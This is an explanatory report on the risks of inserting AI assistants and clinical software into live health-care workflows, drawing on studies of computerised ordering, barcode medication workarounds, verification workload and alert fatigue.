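# Risks of inserting AI assistants into live high-stakes human service workflows

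## How an AI assistant enters a live service

Hospitals, clinics, crisis lines, emergency call rooms and schools are adding AI assistants to live workflows. An AI assistant in these services is software that drafts, summarises, warns, ranks or advises while a person remains responsible for the decision. A live workflow is the sequence of tasks, handovers and conversations through which staff serve people in real time. This work continues while the assistant is being installed, and the assistant can do damage by disrupting staff's existing habits, queues and half-finished tasks, even when most of its answers are right.

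Researchers knew about this problem well before language models. For two decades, researchers in health informatics, the study of information systems in care, have examined hospital software that worked roughly as its makers intended but still caused trouble. The best-known case is computerised ordering of medicines. *NAIL-G*, a framework for teaching nurses about AI, lists alert fatigue, workarounds and documentation errors among the risks that AI shares with those older systems. It also lists newer risks, including hallucinations (fluent but unsupported statements) and output that can vary even when the input stays the same.

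The speed of adoption is new. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveys doctors about AI, and its *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows* put the share who use it in their practices at 81% in 2026, up from 38% in 2023. Much of that use is help with reading. The AMA's *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally* reported that 39% used AI to summarise research and standards of care, and 30% to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes. Some assistants enter a hospital without the hospital introducing them, which leaves it badly placed to monitor or remove them. In June 2026, Maw, Pandita and Burden's *Hospitalists Are Already Using AI* discussed a survey in which two-thirds of hospitalists (doctors who look after inpatients) used AI at work, mostly language models and largely without any integration by their health system.

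### The points of entry in one clinic visit

An AI assistant can first enter a live service before contact, when requests are sorted by urgency, which is usually called triage. For example, a sixty-year-old man wakes with a cough and a tight chest and fills in his clinic's web form. Software sorts the morning's forms by urgency, and a receptionist works down the list. If the software ranks him too low, no clinician will see him for some hours, so the people best able to spot the mistake won't know about it.

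At the patient's appointment, a nurse enters his pulse and blood pressure, and a warning appears that the readings fit early sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The doctor picks an antibiotic, and a second warning appears about an interaction with the patient's blood thinner. Meanwhile, an ambient scribe, a program that listens to the consultation, drafts the note. Because the assistant works during contact with the patient, staff must divide the same few minutes of attention between him and what it puts on the screen.

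After the patient leaves, the doctor corrects the scribe's draft and signs it. Another program drafts his take-home instructions and, two days later, a reply to his message asking whether a rash is normal. Errors at this point are easy to miss, since the next clinician to read a wrong dose in a signed note takes it as correct.

The last point of entry is away from the patient. The clinic's manager runs software over a month of notes to look for missed follow-ups, and a trainee practises on a simulated patient. Nobody is waiting, so there is time to check, but what the trainee learns and what the manager counts as an error will affect later patient visits.

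A crisis line or a school has the same four moments, though the details differ. *From Algorithm to Bedside* (Abdelqader, Alkhateeb and colleagues, 2026) instead sorts clinical AI by function, into diagnostic, predictive, generative, operational and patient-facing tools, and then matches oversight to risk. It recommends only ordinary professional review for patient leaflets and chart summaries, but local testing and mandatory human review for risk alerts and drafted patient messages. It recommends against using unsupervised triage without formal evidence. That ordering fits the clinic visit fairly well. The same language model could write the leaflet and rank the web forms, but the two jobs differ in how long a person has to look at the output and whether anyone can still catch a mistake.

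### What makes the stakes high

Abdelqader and colleagues open with a nurse whose pager goes off at 2 a.m. because an algorithm has flagged possible sepsis. The patient has no fever and looks well. It is the algorithm's third sepsis alert of the shift, and the nurse has seconds to decide whether to trust it.

Shortage of time is the most obvious condition of these services, but there are others. The people they serve are often ill, frightened, very young or in crisis, and few are in a position to notice an error, let alone dispute it. Many decisions cannot be undone. An ambulance sent to one address is not available for another, and a caller who hangs up may never ring back. Staff learn the outcomes late or not at all. A doctor who sends a patient home often doesn't hear whether the patient got better or went to a different hospital that night.

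Of these problems, the lack of feedback on outcomes is probably the worst for an assistant. People learn how far to trust a colleague by seeing how the colleague's decisions turn out. Staff who rarely see outcomes cannot do that with software, so they judge it by how confident its output looks or how much it has annoyed them recently.

### The written procedure and the work itself

Software designers tend to start from the procedure because it is written down. Safety researchers call that version "work-as-imagined" and distinguish it from "work-as-done", which is what staff actually do. The gap can be large. In *Using Functional Resonance Analysis Methodology to identify potential safety improvements*, a study of a veterinary hospital, the written procedure for giving medicines by infusion had seven tasks, while the researchers' map of the real process had 43 functions, some of them running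 at the same time.

*Where the rubber meets the road* (Clay-Williams, Hounsgaard and Hollnagel, 2015) applies the same mapping method to two draft guidelines for intensive care units, one Danish and one Australian. The method involves breaking a procedure into functions and identifying what starts each one, what it produces, what must already be in place, and what people, time and controls it needs. Mapping revealed problems in both guidelines, which had looked ready to use. The Danish one, on moving patients from intensive care to a medical ward, depended on a joint meeting at short notice between a doctor and a nurse from each department. Most of the later steps needed something from that meeting, which the clinicians agreed was unrealistic once they saw the map. No step served the guideline's main purpose of making patients and relatives feel secure about the move. The Australian guideline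 set green, amber and red states for bed capacity. Staff who followed it exactly could not have completed several of its activities, and it omitted the step that releases spare beds for surgery when the unit is green.

Clinicians fixed those paper drafts in discussion, but an assistant built on the same assumptions is harder to challenge. *Guideline developers are not the only experts*, a commentary on sepsis pathways in primary care, gives an everyday example. Experienced family doctors can often tell that a patient is safe to send home, so some patients never have a full set of vital signs taken. A sepsis pathway depends on the full set. If the clinic makes taking it compulsory, staff will find abnormal readings in people who do not have sepsis and would previously have gone home without harm, and the pathway will then require further investigation. The doctors' shortcut does sometimes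 miss a reading that mattered. But installing a sepsis warning that depends on those readings changes how the clinic works, even if nobody intended it to.

*Improving Explainability and Integrability of Medical AI* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines integrability as how far a tool can join clinical work with minimal disruption. Integrability requires more than interoperability, the technical ability of systems to exchange data. One of the 22 studies reviewed in the paper followed rural clinics in China, where doctors saw many patients a day amid constant interruptions. The clinics' decision-support tool assumed a slow, standardised consultation, and it recommended tests and medicines that the clinics did not have.

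This leads to the sociotechnical view, which treats safety as a property of people, tasks, software and organisation together. Its standard statement in health care is Sittig and Singh's 2010 paper, *A new sociotechnical model for studying health information technology*, which sets out eight dimensions. According to *Safety Assurance Factors for Electronic Health Record Resilience (SAFER)*, they built the model in response to the difficulties clinicians and organisations had with electronic records. The right-hand column of the table below applies each dimension to the drug warning from the clinic visit.

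| Dimension | What it covers | A question about the drug warning |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware and software | The equipment and programs that run clinical applications | Does the warning load before the doctor signs? |
| Clinical content | The text, numbers and images in the system | Is the list of the patient's medicines current? |
| Human–computer interface | Whatever users see, touch or hear | Does a grave warning look like a trivial one? |
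| People | Everyone involved, from developers to patients | Does a temporary doctor know what it means? |
| Workflow and communication | The steps that get care tasks done | Who tells the pharmacy if the drug changes? |
| Internal organisation | Policies, procedures and culture | May the doctor dismiss it without giving a reason? |
| External rules | Laws and regulations | Who answers for a dismissed warning? |
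| Measurement and monitoring | Tracking of intended and unintended effects | Does anyone count the dismissals? |

Sittig and Singh argue that the eight dimensions are interdependent and have no order or ranking. The same software can therefore be safe in one clinic and unsafe in another. The US Institute of Medicine made this point in 2012, calling safety an "emergent property of a larger system" (quoted in *Health IT Safety*, from the patient-safety magazine PSQH). PSQH also criticizes models of this kind for looking only at information technology, which is one component among several. Another weakness is that the dimensions show investigators where to look but give them no way to predict which one will fail.

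### The basic measures

Three numbers describe how well a warning or test separates people who have a condition from those who don't. StatPearls' *Diagnostic Testing Accuracy*, a clinical reference text, gives the example of a blood test on 1,000 people, 384 of whom have a disease. Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the test flags, here 369 of 384 (96.1%). Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom the test does not flag, here 558 of 616 (90.6%). Positive predictive value is the share of flags that are correct, here 369 of 427 (86.4%).

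Staff live with the third number, and it depends on how common the condition is. Writing *p* for that frequency,

$$\text{PPV} = \frac{\text{sensitivity} \times p}{\text{sensitivity} \times p + (1 - \text{specificity}) \times (1 - p)}$$

In the StatPearls example, more than a third of the people tested are ill. Among 10,000 people of whom 1% are ill, the same test would correctly flag 96 of the 100 ill people and wrongly flag about 932 of the 9,900 healthy ones, so fewer than one flag in ten would be right. A supplier's sensitivity and specificity figures, taken from a ward full of sick patients, can therefore give a poor idea of how often an assistant's flags will be right in a clinic where most people are well.

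Other measures cover the service as a whole. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement's *Model for Improvement* distinguishes three kinds. An outcome measure records what happened to the people served, such as average blood sugar among patients with diabetes. A process measure records how the work was done, such as the share of those patients whose blood sugar the clinic measured twice in the past year. A balancing measure shows whether a change has caused new problems elsewhere. For example, a hospital that wants to take patients off the ventilator sooner after surgery should check that doctors are not having to put more of them back on. For the scribe in the clinic visit, the quality of the note would be a process measure and the patient's recovery an outcome measure. The time doctors spend correcting drafts in the evening could be a balancing measure. An assistant can improve any one of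 these measures while the others stay the same or get worse.

### From output to harm

*From model failure to system harm* (Sebin and Karaman Sebin, 2026) describes how a failure can lead to harm in five stages. A weakness in the data or design affects the assistant's behaviour; staff accept, question or ignore the output; their response changes a test, a referral or a treatment; and that change may lead to harm. Somebody can interrupt this sequence at any stage, so a false alarm that a nurse recognises takes up only a moment. Correct recommendations can also do harm if they send a specialist clinic more patients than it can see, or give staff checks they have no time to do.

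The main routes are these:

- The assistant adds steps or shifts tasks from one group of staff to another, and people respond with workarounds, informal ways of getting the job done when the official software gets in the way.
- Staff who receive too many warnings, or too many wrong ones, stop responding to them, which is alert fatigue.
- Staff who find the output usually right check it less than it needs, which is automation bias.
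- After long enough with the assistant, some lose the ability to do the task unaided, which is deskilling.
- Performance changes as the patients, the data or the software change, which is drift, and a service that tested the tool once may not notice.
- Errors fall more heavily on some groups, as when an algorithm that took past spending as a proxy for medical need underestimated how ill Black patients were.

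Nobody knows how often these routes end in injury. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite an analysis of 266 safety reports on devices that use machine learning, of which 16% described actual harm. But the total number of uses is unknown, and the reports seldom separate the AI's role from that of the hardware or the people involved. The paper also lists deskilling among the effects that are poorly quantified. Few studies trace an assistant's effects through to patients, although a trial in Kenyan primary care did. The paper cites a 2026 review that found 4,609 published studies of language models in clinical use. Of these, 1,048 used real patient data, and 19 of those were prospective randomised trials.

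### When the output leads to an action

*AI for Health Care Quality and Patient Safety* (Xu, Veillard and Kong, 2026) is the broadest recent survey of this literature. It is a scoping review, which charts what researchers have studied without pooling the results into one estimate. It started with 43,394 database records and charted 275. In the studies that showed real-world benefit, the output led straight to a specific action that the person seeing it could take. During surgery, a warning that blood pressure was about to fall went to an anaesthetist who could act at once. In colonoscopy, the software marked a possible growth in the doctor's field of view at the moment of decision. Sepsis warnings had more variable results. Someone has to interpret them and escalate them through a team, and then several people have to change what they do.

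The pattern is plausible, but it is Xu and colleagues' interpretation, which they did not test. A growth on a screen is also much easier to verify than early sepsis, so quick confirmation may explain the successes as much as quick action does. The successes also depend partly on what the trials measured. The surgery trial measured the depth and duration of low blood pressure, and two of the colonoscopy trials measured the detection of growths. These measures do not directly show whether patients lived longer or felt better.

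Only 13 of the 275 records (4.7%) reported verified measures of workflow, process or human response, such as how often staff accepted or dismissed an alert, or how long they took to act. Another 249 described a real-world setting but gave no such measure. The true figure is likely higher, because 169 of the records were themselves reviews and the charting relied mostly on titles and abstracts. But even if all 13 came from the 106 primary studies, that would be about one in eight, even though the selection rules favoured papers that mentioned deployment or prospective testing. Xu and colleagues point out that without such measures, it is hard to tell whether a disappointing assistant failed because of the model, the interface, how the hospital introduced it, or the clinical pathway for acting on its output.

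## Disrupted work and workarounds

Much of what health informatics researchers know about disrupted work goes back to one children's hospital in Pittsburgh. In autumn 2002 it replaced handwritten orders with computerised physician order entry, software that doctors use to order medicines, tests and treatments. Like many American hospitals, it was responding to a 1999 Institute of Medicine report on medical error, and it expected the software to make care safer. Clinicians received training three months before the switch, which took six days and covered the whole hospital.

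*Unexpected Increased Mortality After Implementation* (Han, Carcillo and colleagues, 2005) reports deaths among children whom other hospitals had transferred to Pittsburgh for specialised care. Their median age was nine months, and more than half went to intensive care. In the 13 months before the switch, 39 of 1,394 died (2.80%). In the five months after it, 36 of 548 died (6.57%); at the earlier rate, about 15 would have died. After adjustment for other predictors of death, the odds of dying were 3.28 times as high as before the switch (95% confidence interval 1.94 to 5.55).

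The software had also done some of what the hospital bought it for. *Computerized order system linked with increased pediatric mortality* (Carr and First, 2014) reports that an earlier study at the same hospital had found a significant fall in injuries from medicines (adverse drug events). A hospital that tracked only those injuries would have called the project a success.

### Where the delays came from

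A child who arrives in shock may need several drugs within minutes. Most of the proposed causes of the extra deaths concern those minutes.

Before the switch, staff could prepare orders while the child was still on the way. The new software did not accept orders until the child had arrived at the hospital and been registered in the admissions system, so staff had to complete a clerical step before treatment instead of during it.

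The hospital also moved the dispensing of drugs, including those that raise dangerously low blood pressure, from a satellite pharmacy near the patients to the central pharmacy. Joseph Carcillo, one of Han's co-authors, described the effect in Relias Media's *Study: Implementation of CPOE can raise mortality*. A bedside nurse used to go to a dispensing cabinet and make up a drug straight away. After the switch, the team could get the drug only by ordering it through the computer.

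Entering a single order also took one to two minutes on the new system, compared with a few seconds by hand. Carcillo estimated that each child coming into intensive care required 10 to 20 clicks, on software that he thought suited a general ward. The wireless network slowed down at busy times. After a doctor sent an order, the system locked the child's record until the pharmacist had finished with it, so the doctor could not add another order if the child got worse. A clinician's commentary on MDedge adds that the hospital had no working order sets (ready-made groups of orders that a doctor can issue together), and that a nurse had to activate each order after the doctor had placed it.

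Finally, doctors and nurses talked less. Intensive care nurses spent much of their time at a terminal away from the bed, and doctors who were typing gave less attention to stabilising the child. Conversation in an emergency can help catch mistakes, because a nurse who hears a doctor say a dose aloud can question it.

Soon after Han's paper appeared, Sittig, Ash and Zhang (2006) discussed most of these causes in *Lessons from "Unexpected increased mortality"*. Many of the delays came one after another, so they added up. A child had to wait for registration, then for the typing, then for the nurse's activation, then for a pharmacist in another part of the building. Any one of these waits might have been tolerable, and all of them could happen without a software error.

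### The same software in Seattle

A children's hospital in Seattle installed the same system in its intensive care unit, with a different result. Leaders from the two hospitals had met beforehand to work out what had gone wrong in Pittsburgh. *Computerized provider order entry implementation* (Del Beccaro, Jeffries and Eisenberg, 2006) describes how Seattle prepared standard order sets and found other ways to shorten order entry. The hospital also kept a way to get drugs outside the system in an emergency and told doctors and nurses to keep talking face to face. Mortality was 4.2% in the 13 months before the switch and 3.46% in the 13 months after, a difference small enough that it could be due to chance.

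Seattle kept both the system and the emergency exception. Carcillo had wanted a similar exception in Pittsburgh, and predicted that a hospital would say there was no point in having the system if staff needed a way around it.

### What a before-and-after comparison can show

Each study compares one hospital at two times. This can show that deaths rose, by how much, and whether chance is a likely explanation. It can also adjust for recorded differences, such as how ill the patients were. Attributing the remaining increase to the software requires assuming that nothing else changed, but in Pittsburgh a great deal did.

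One problem is that the two periods in Han's data covered different parts of the year. The data run from October 2001 to March 2003, so the 13 months before the switch included every season, while the five months after it fell roughly between November and March. Infants get more chest infections in winter, and airway problems were the most common reason for transfer. However, the number of transfers hardly changed, from about 107 a month before the switch to 110 after, and the adjustment for severity should have removed part of any seasonal effect, though perhaps not all of it.

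Critics gave more weight to the other changes that came with the software. Schneider, Spooner and colleagues (2006), in *Perceived Increase in Mortality After Process and Policy Changes*, listed the registration rule, the move to a central pharmacy, the separation of doctors from nurses and the new staff roles alongside order entry. In their title, they attributed the perceived increase to the process and policy changes. *Does Computerized Physician Order Entry (CPOE) Kill Sick Kids?* (2007), a short commentary, also declined to infer cause and effect from a retrospective design, though its author was startled by the "blistering" six-day rollout. Carr and First also objected that the five months may have been mostly a period of adjustment to the new system.

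These objections are stronger as a defence of the software than of the installation. The hospital introduced the rules, the pharmacy move and the program together, and sick children were exposed to all three. Deaths during the adjustment period should still count, because that period is part of the risk of putting a tool into live work. The installation as a whole probably contributed to the rise, but the data are not enough to determine how much of the threefold difference it explains or how much each change contributed.

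The Seattle study supports this reading less firmly than it first appears to. For *Impact of CPOE on mortality rates*, Ammenwerth, Talmon and colleagues (2006) gathered comments from seven experts in the United States and Europe, who judged the two studies "almost non-comparable" because their designs and rollouts differed so much. The Pittsburgh study followed transferred children throughout the hospital, and the Seattle study followed one intensive care unit. The better preparation may well have saved lives, but the studies differed in too many other ways to prove it.

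A finding of "no significant change" may also fail to rule out a substantial rise in deaths. *Impact of computerized physician order entry (CPOE) system on the outcome* (Al-Dorzi, Tamim and colleagues, 2011) studied an adult intensive care unit in Riyadh that had spent a year preparing order sets and then had technical support day and night for two weeks. The adjusted odds of death in the unit were practically unchanged, at 0.98 times the earlier figure. But the study had an 80% chance of detecting a rise in mortality only if it reached 5.2 percentage points, and the rise in Pittsburgh was 3.8 points. Another study of critically ill children, cited in the same paper, gave an odds ratio of 0.71 with an interval from 0.32 to 1.57, which is compatible with either a large fall in the odds of death or a rise of more than half.

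Unlike the Pittsburgh study, most of the wider evidence points to lower mortality. Stanford Medicine (2010) reported a 20% fall in mortality at Lucile Packard Children's Hospital over the 18 months after it adopted computerised ordering, though other projects there may have helped. *Impact of computerized provider order entry (CPOE) on length of stay* (Lyons, Sward and colleagues, 2016) found lower mortality and shorter stays among 66,186 patients at an academic medical centre. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients* (2024) pooled 42 studies of electronic records. Mortality was lower with the records in 24 of them, though 15 of those results were inconclusive. It was higher in the other 18, but the rise was statistically significant in only two, one of which has the same odds ratio as the Pittsburgh study.

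So Pittsburgh is an outlier. But dismissing it because of its design would mean discounting much of the favourable evidence too. *The effectiveness of computerized order entry at reducing preventable adverse drug events* (2014) linked computerised ordering to about half as many preventable drug injuries as paper, and 13 of its 16 studies were before-and-after comparisons. The review also left out studies of children.

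Al-Dorzi and colleagues offer a sensible explanation for the varied results. The Riyadh unit already had well-organised paper order sets, some of which had improved survival after head injury, and the project mostly copied them onto a screen, so there was little left to gain. A hospital with chaotic paper orders could see a large improvement from the same program. An assistant's effect on a service therefore depends a good deal on what it replaces.

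### Errors that ordering software invites

The Pittsburgh deaths probably had more to do with delay than with wrong orders, but ordering software can also produce wrong orders. In *Role of computerized physician order entry systems in facilitating medication errors* (2005), the sociologist Ross Koppel and colleagues studied a system at the Hospital of the University of Pennsylvania between 2002 and 2004. They surveyed 261 junior doctors, 88% of those who used the system, ran five focus groups and 32 long interviews, and shadowed doctors and nurses at work. They identified 22 ways the system made medication errors more likely.

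*Technology can cause medication errors, study finds* (Chin, 2005) describes 22 problems with hospital prescribing software. The software displayed dose sizes based on the pharmacy's purchasing decisions, and doctors misread them as clinical guidance. A doctor who wanted to see all of one patient's drugs might have to open 20 screens, so some ordered a new dose without cancelling the old one. Patients' names were close together in small type and did not appear on every screen. If one doctor forgot to log out, the next could prescribe for the wrong patient. Ten of the problems came from the technology itself and its poor connection to other hospital systems. The other 12 came from a mismatch between the software and the way staff worked.

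Critics objected within days that the system was old. It dated from the late 1960s, its maker had stopped selling it in the late 1990s, and the Pennsylvania hospital had replaced it in 2004. David Bates, whose research had found that computerised ordering cut medication errors by up to 80%, pointed out that the researchers had not measured whether errors rose or fell overall. Koppel accepted that newer systems had fewer of these faults, but said he had seen them introduce new ones.

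Bates's objection is correct, and it limits what the number 22 can show. The number counts kinds of error, based largely on staff reports, and would be the same whether the system had doubled errors or halved them. But a total can also hide a change in the kinds of error. *Medication errors*, a comparison of handwritten and computerised orders in an intensive care unit, found a smaller proportion of errors with the computer. Yet all three of the intercepted errors that could have caused permanent harm or death came from computerised orders. Three cases are too few to establish how often such errors occur, but they show why an overall error rate can be a poor guide to safety.

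### Workarounds at the bedside

Staff usually develop workarounds when software doesn't fit their work. The best evidence on these workarounds comes from barcode systems for giving medicines, a simple and clearly worthwhile hospital safeguard. The nurse scans the patient's wristband and then the drug's packaging, and the computer checks both against the doctor's order and sounds an alarm if they don't match.

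In *Workarounds to Barcode Medication Administration Systems*, Koppel, Wetterneck and colleagues (2008) identified 15 types of workaround at five American hospitals they studied from 2003 to 2006. They shadowed nurses, interviewed staff, sat in on meetings, took part in a formal analysis of how the barcoding process could fail, and read a month of logs covering 307,698 doses.

Seven of the 15 workarounds leave out a step, such as scanning the wristband or reading the drug's name. One changes the order of steps: the nurse records a medicine as given before the patient has swallowed it. The other seven add something that no procedure allows. Nurses printed spare copies of patients' barcodes and stuck them on doorframes, clipboards and carts, or wore them on their sleeves. Some carried several patients' drugs on one tray after scanning them all together. Some scanned one packet four times instead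 of scanning four packets, which works only if all four contain the same drug at the same strength. Others turned off the alarm's sound to avoid waking people.

None of this was malicious. The researchers traced the 15 types to 31 probable causes, most of them dull.

| Kind of cause | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | 11 | Flat batteries; a lost connection; a computer cart too big for the patient's room |
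| Task | 3 | Scanning slower than other methods; packaging thrown away before the scan |
| Organisation | 12 | The pharmacy sends the wrong tablet size; too few nurses; damaged or hidden barcodes |
| Patient | 2 | A wristband under sterile drapes; a patient who is asleep or agitated |
| Surroundings | 3 | Drugs in a distant refrigerator; noise that drowns the alarm; areas where the scanner does not work |

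In some cases the label that hid a barcode was a reminder to scan the barcode.

Each workaround had several causes, and each cause contributed to several workarounds, so no single repair would have removed many of them. Nurses gave 10.3% of doses without a confirming scan that month. The system was still useful. Over a later year at four of the hospitals, nurses apparently changed what they were doing after 23,828 of its warnings, or nearly four for every thousand scans. Koppel and colleagues concluded that more rules would probably not help, and that with rare exceptions "it should be easier to follow policy than work around it".

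They did not measure whether workarounds led to errors, but a Dutch team did. For *Association between workarounds and medication administration errors in bar-code-assisted medication administration*, van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues (2018) sent trained pharmacy students to accompany nurses on drug rounds in four hospitals. The nurses knew the students were watching but not exactly what they were recording. The students observed 5,793 doses for 1,230 patients. After adjustment, the odds of an error were 3.06 times as high when the nurse had used a workaround (interval 2.49 to 3.78).

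A follow-up on the same data, *Factors associated with workarounds in barcode‐assisted medication administration in hospitals* (van der Veen, Taxis and colleagues, 2020), found that most of the doses (3,633, or 62.7%) involved at least one workaround. (The 2018 abstract gives the share as 66%.) The most common was scanning nothing, which made up 36% of workarounds, and in another 28% the patient had no wristband to scan.

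The follow-up also gives a reason to be cautious about the threefold figure. Where each nurse had six or more patients, the odds of a workaround were 5.61 times those on better-staffed shifts. The odds were 3.60 times as high on the late evening round as on the morning one. The nurse's experience made no significant difference. An overloaded nurse may skip the scan and miss a dose without the skipped scan causing the missed dose, and 78% of the errors were missed doses. The study's protocol, *Association Between Workarounds and Medication Administration Errors in Bar Code-Assisted Medication Administration* (van der Veen, van den Bemt and colleagues, 2017), lists planned adjustments for the hospital, the ward, the day, the time of the round and several features of the drugs, but not for the number of patients per nurse. Staffing probably explains some of the association between workarounds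 and errors, and disciplining nurses for not scanning would not fix understaffing.

Better scanners have not removed these difficulties. *Facilitators and Barriers Associated With the Use of Barcode Technologies* (2025), a review of qualitative studies, found that barcodes improved accuracy and consistency, but that interruptions and a poor fit with clinical work could easily undo both improvements.

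### Repairs and removed safeguards

According to the Dutch protocol, short-stay surgical patients in some of the hospitals wore no wristbands, and the official practice was to attach the bands to the medication cart. Koppel and colleagues had listed much the same practice as a workaround, so whether an act breaks the rules is evidently a poor test of whether it is dangerous.

Lichtner and Dowding, in *Mindful Workarounds in Bar Code Medication Administration*, propose a better test, which is to ask whether the safeguard's checks still happen. A barcode system protects the patient through four of them:

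- The nurse confirms that the barcode belongs to this patient, for example by asking for a name and date of birth.
- Scanning that barcode opens the right patient's record.
- Scanning the drug confirms that it matches the order in that record.
- The nurse does all this for one patient at a time, before giving the drug, and pays attention to any alarm.

Suppose a patient's wristband has come off and is lying on the bedside table. A nurse who asks for the patient's name and date of birth, compares them with the band and then scans it has broken procedure, but has kept every check and worked around a gap in the design. If the nurse instead picks the patient's name from a list on the screen, the check on the patient's identity is lost, and the nurse may give a correctly scanned drug to the wrong person. Lichtner and Dowding say that losing this check "nullifies" the protection.

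Full compliance is not always safe either. If a doctor has entered an order in the wrong patient's record, every scan will match, and only a nurse who knows the patient is likely to object. Lichtner and Dowding offer an argument without data, and they do not estimate how many real workarounds would pass their test. The most common ones in the Dutch study seem to fail it, since a nurse who scans nothing gets no help from the computer.

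Skipping a check is sometimes the right choice. When a nurse has to give a drug urgently, the delay from scanning it might do more harm than the scan could prevent. Seattle dealt with this by making the emergency route official, so staff could use it without breaking a rule and managers knew it existed. An informal workaround has neither advantage, and it hides the fault that made it necessary, because the work still gets done and nobody reports a problem. Koppel and colleagues suspected that hospitals had adopted some workarounds as best practice before the study began, in which case it would have missed them.

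### Checking the assistant's work

An AI assistant can add work, as the Pittsburgh ordering system did, and most of the added work is checking. *When AI Becomes Extra Work* (Modi, 2026) calls this verification work, the extra effort of confirming, acknowledging or rejecting a recommendation before acting. For example, a program may flag a patient as at high risk of getting worse. The nurse may already know this from looking at the patient, but someone still has to open the data behind the score, acknowledge the flag and record whether they agree. Clinicians used to make this judgement without documenting it, and the extra steps may not change the patient's treatment.

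The tasks also accumulate, because a hospital may run several assistants from different suppliers inside one record system, each with its own prompts that require a documented reply. Modi argues that hospitals tend to add these tools to the old workflow without removing anything. Many procedures also make it harder to disagree with a recommendation than to agree, because a clinician who dismisses one has to explain why, and managers may be counting the dismissals.

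Modi's article is a single-author perspective that relies mostly on other people's studies of workload and burnout, which show associations rather than causation. Some of those studies found that clinicians spent less time on each note after an AI tool was introduced but reported more mental fatigue. It is plausible that the tools contribute to the fatigue, since correcting a draft takes a different kind of attention from writing one, but hospitals with tired staff may also be more likely to buy them. Direct measurements would help, but Xu and colleagues found few.

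The barcode studies suggest that people will work around checks that are slow. Suppose that writing a note takes a doctor five minutes, and that an assistant's draft takes three minutes to check properly and ten seconds to sign. A doctor who checks the draft saves two minutes, while one who signs without checking saves almost five. On busy afternoons, signing without checking will spread. This workaround is dangerous because it removes the safeguard, which was the doctor's reading, and from outside it looks like efficient use of the software. A service that measures success by notes signed and minutes saved will rate its least careful users highest.

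Lichtner and Dowding's test applies quite well to AI drafts. If a doctor is told to correct each draft at the desk but does it in the corridor before seeing the next patient, the check still works. Signing the whole day's drafts together at seven in the evening mostly defeats the check, for the same reason that scanning several patients' drugs at once is risky. Designers can make timely correction easier by showing the draft while the consultation is still fresh in the doctor's mind. Timing also mattered in the Kenyan clinics, where the assistant's makers had to work out when its prompts should appear.

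### Tools that staff bring in themselves

Sometimes the AI assistant is itself the workaround. When the hospital's own software is slow to answer a treatment question or can't answer it, a doctor may turn to a free program on a phone that answers in seconds. The survey of hospitalists suggests that this has become common.

ICT&health's *Hospital blocks AI tool over patient data concerns* (2026), drawing on reporting by the news outlet STAT, describes how Monument Health, which runs services in South Dakota and Wyoming, blocked OpenEvidence when it learned that one physician had put details from over 100 patient records into the program. OpenEvidence is a program that finds and summarises medical research in answer to clinicians' questions. Monument Health's chief information officer, Patrick Woodard, then faced objections to the block.

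The program's wide use helps explain the objections. A study in the medical journal *JAMA* counted 271 million questions to OpenEvidence from 952,008 American clinicians between January 2024 and June 2026, an average of about 285 each. A third of physicians' questions were about treating and managing patients. The study did not establish whether the answers were right, how often clinicians acted on them, or whether patients did better as a result.

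The Monument case is mixed when judged by which checks survive. The physician may have been filling a real gap, since evidence that fits a particular patient is hard to find between appointments. But the hospital lost control over where its patients' information went, and it lost any chance to check the program's advice. If a treatment later turns out badly, the patient's record may not show that a program was involved.

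Blocking the program protects the data only if staff then stop using such tools, and the physician will still have questions. Koppel and colleagues would expect some clinicians to find a workaround, perhaps a general chatbot on a personal phone, which would be harder for the hospital to detect. Some other organisations have instead built such programs into their electronic records. This gives staff an official option that may be as quick as the unofficial one, and the hospital can monitor its use. It also adds another assistant whose output somebody has to check.

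## Alerts that staff stop heeding

A doctor can leave an AI draft until the end of the clinic, but an alert often appears in the middle of another task and stays on the screen until someone responds. Researchers have studied computer alerts about drugs, allergies and overdue tests for many years, and have found that staff dismiss most of them.

### Overload and desensitisation

Alert fatigue has two main explanations. One is overload, in which clinicians receive more information than they have the time or attention to sort, so they miss useful alerts among useless ones. The other is desensitisation, in which clinicians respond less to an alert the more often they see it. Both could be true, but they call for different fixes. A hospital should cut useless alerts if its staff are overloaded, and retire old alerts or change how they look if staff are desensitised.

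Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) tested both explanations in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, using the records of 112 primary care clinicians at a network of health centres in and around New York. Between January 2010 and June 2013 these clinicians received almost 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccines and cancer screening, and about 326,000 alerts about drug interactions and allergies. A typical clinician got more than 4,000 reminders and around 1,000 drug alerts a year.

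If overload was the cause, acceptance should have been lower among clinicians who saw more patients, had sicker patients, received more alerts per visit or received more repeats. The researchers defined a repeat as the same alert to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. They used repeats as a stand-in for uninformative alerts because there were more than a million alerts, too many to review by hand. Each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, so two more would roughly halve it (0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49). Each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats was associated with a further 10% drop. The number of patients or visits made no measurable difference.

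These figures come from comparing different clinicians, not from tracking each clinician through busy and quiet days. Clinicians who receive more reminders may have patients for whom the reminders are less suitable. Clinicians who received more drug alerts per visit also accepted more of their reminders, which is hard to explain by overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect that this result reflects an unmeasured difference between patients, such as how many medicines they take.

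The researchers tested for desensitisation by following six new reminders month by month. If clinicians were becoming desensitised, acceptance should have peaked early and then declined. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination in patients over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the flu season. The sample was small, though, and the health centres had used the same record system since 2003, so some clinicians may already have been thoroughly used to its alerts when the new ones were launched.

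Other studies did find that responses declined over time. Ancker and colleagues cite one in which doctors' response to an alert about recruiting patients for clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. *Temporal Change in Alert Override Rate* (Cha, Jung and colleagues, 2020) followed 993 doctors at a Seoul hospital for 18 months after the hospital launched a new record system. Overrides began to rise more steeply after about a year, and the average doctor's rate was 4.9 percentage points higher in the last six months than in the first twelve. The rise was larger among doctors who received more alerts, which is consistent with both overload and desensitisation. The evidence for overload is stronger so far, but it is too early to rule out desensitisation.

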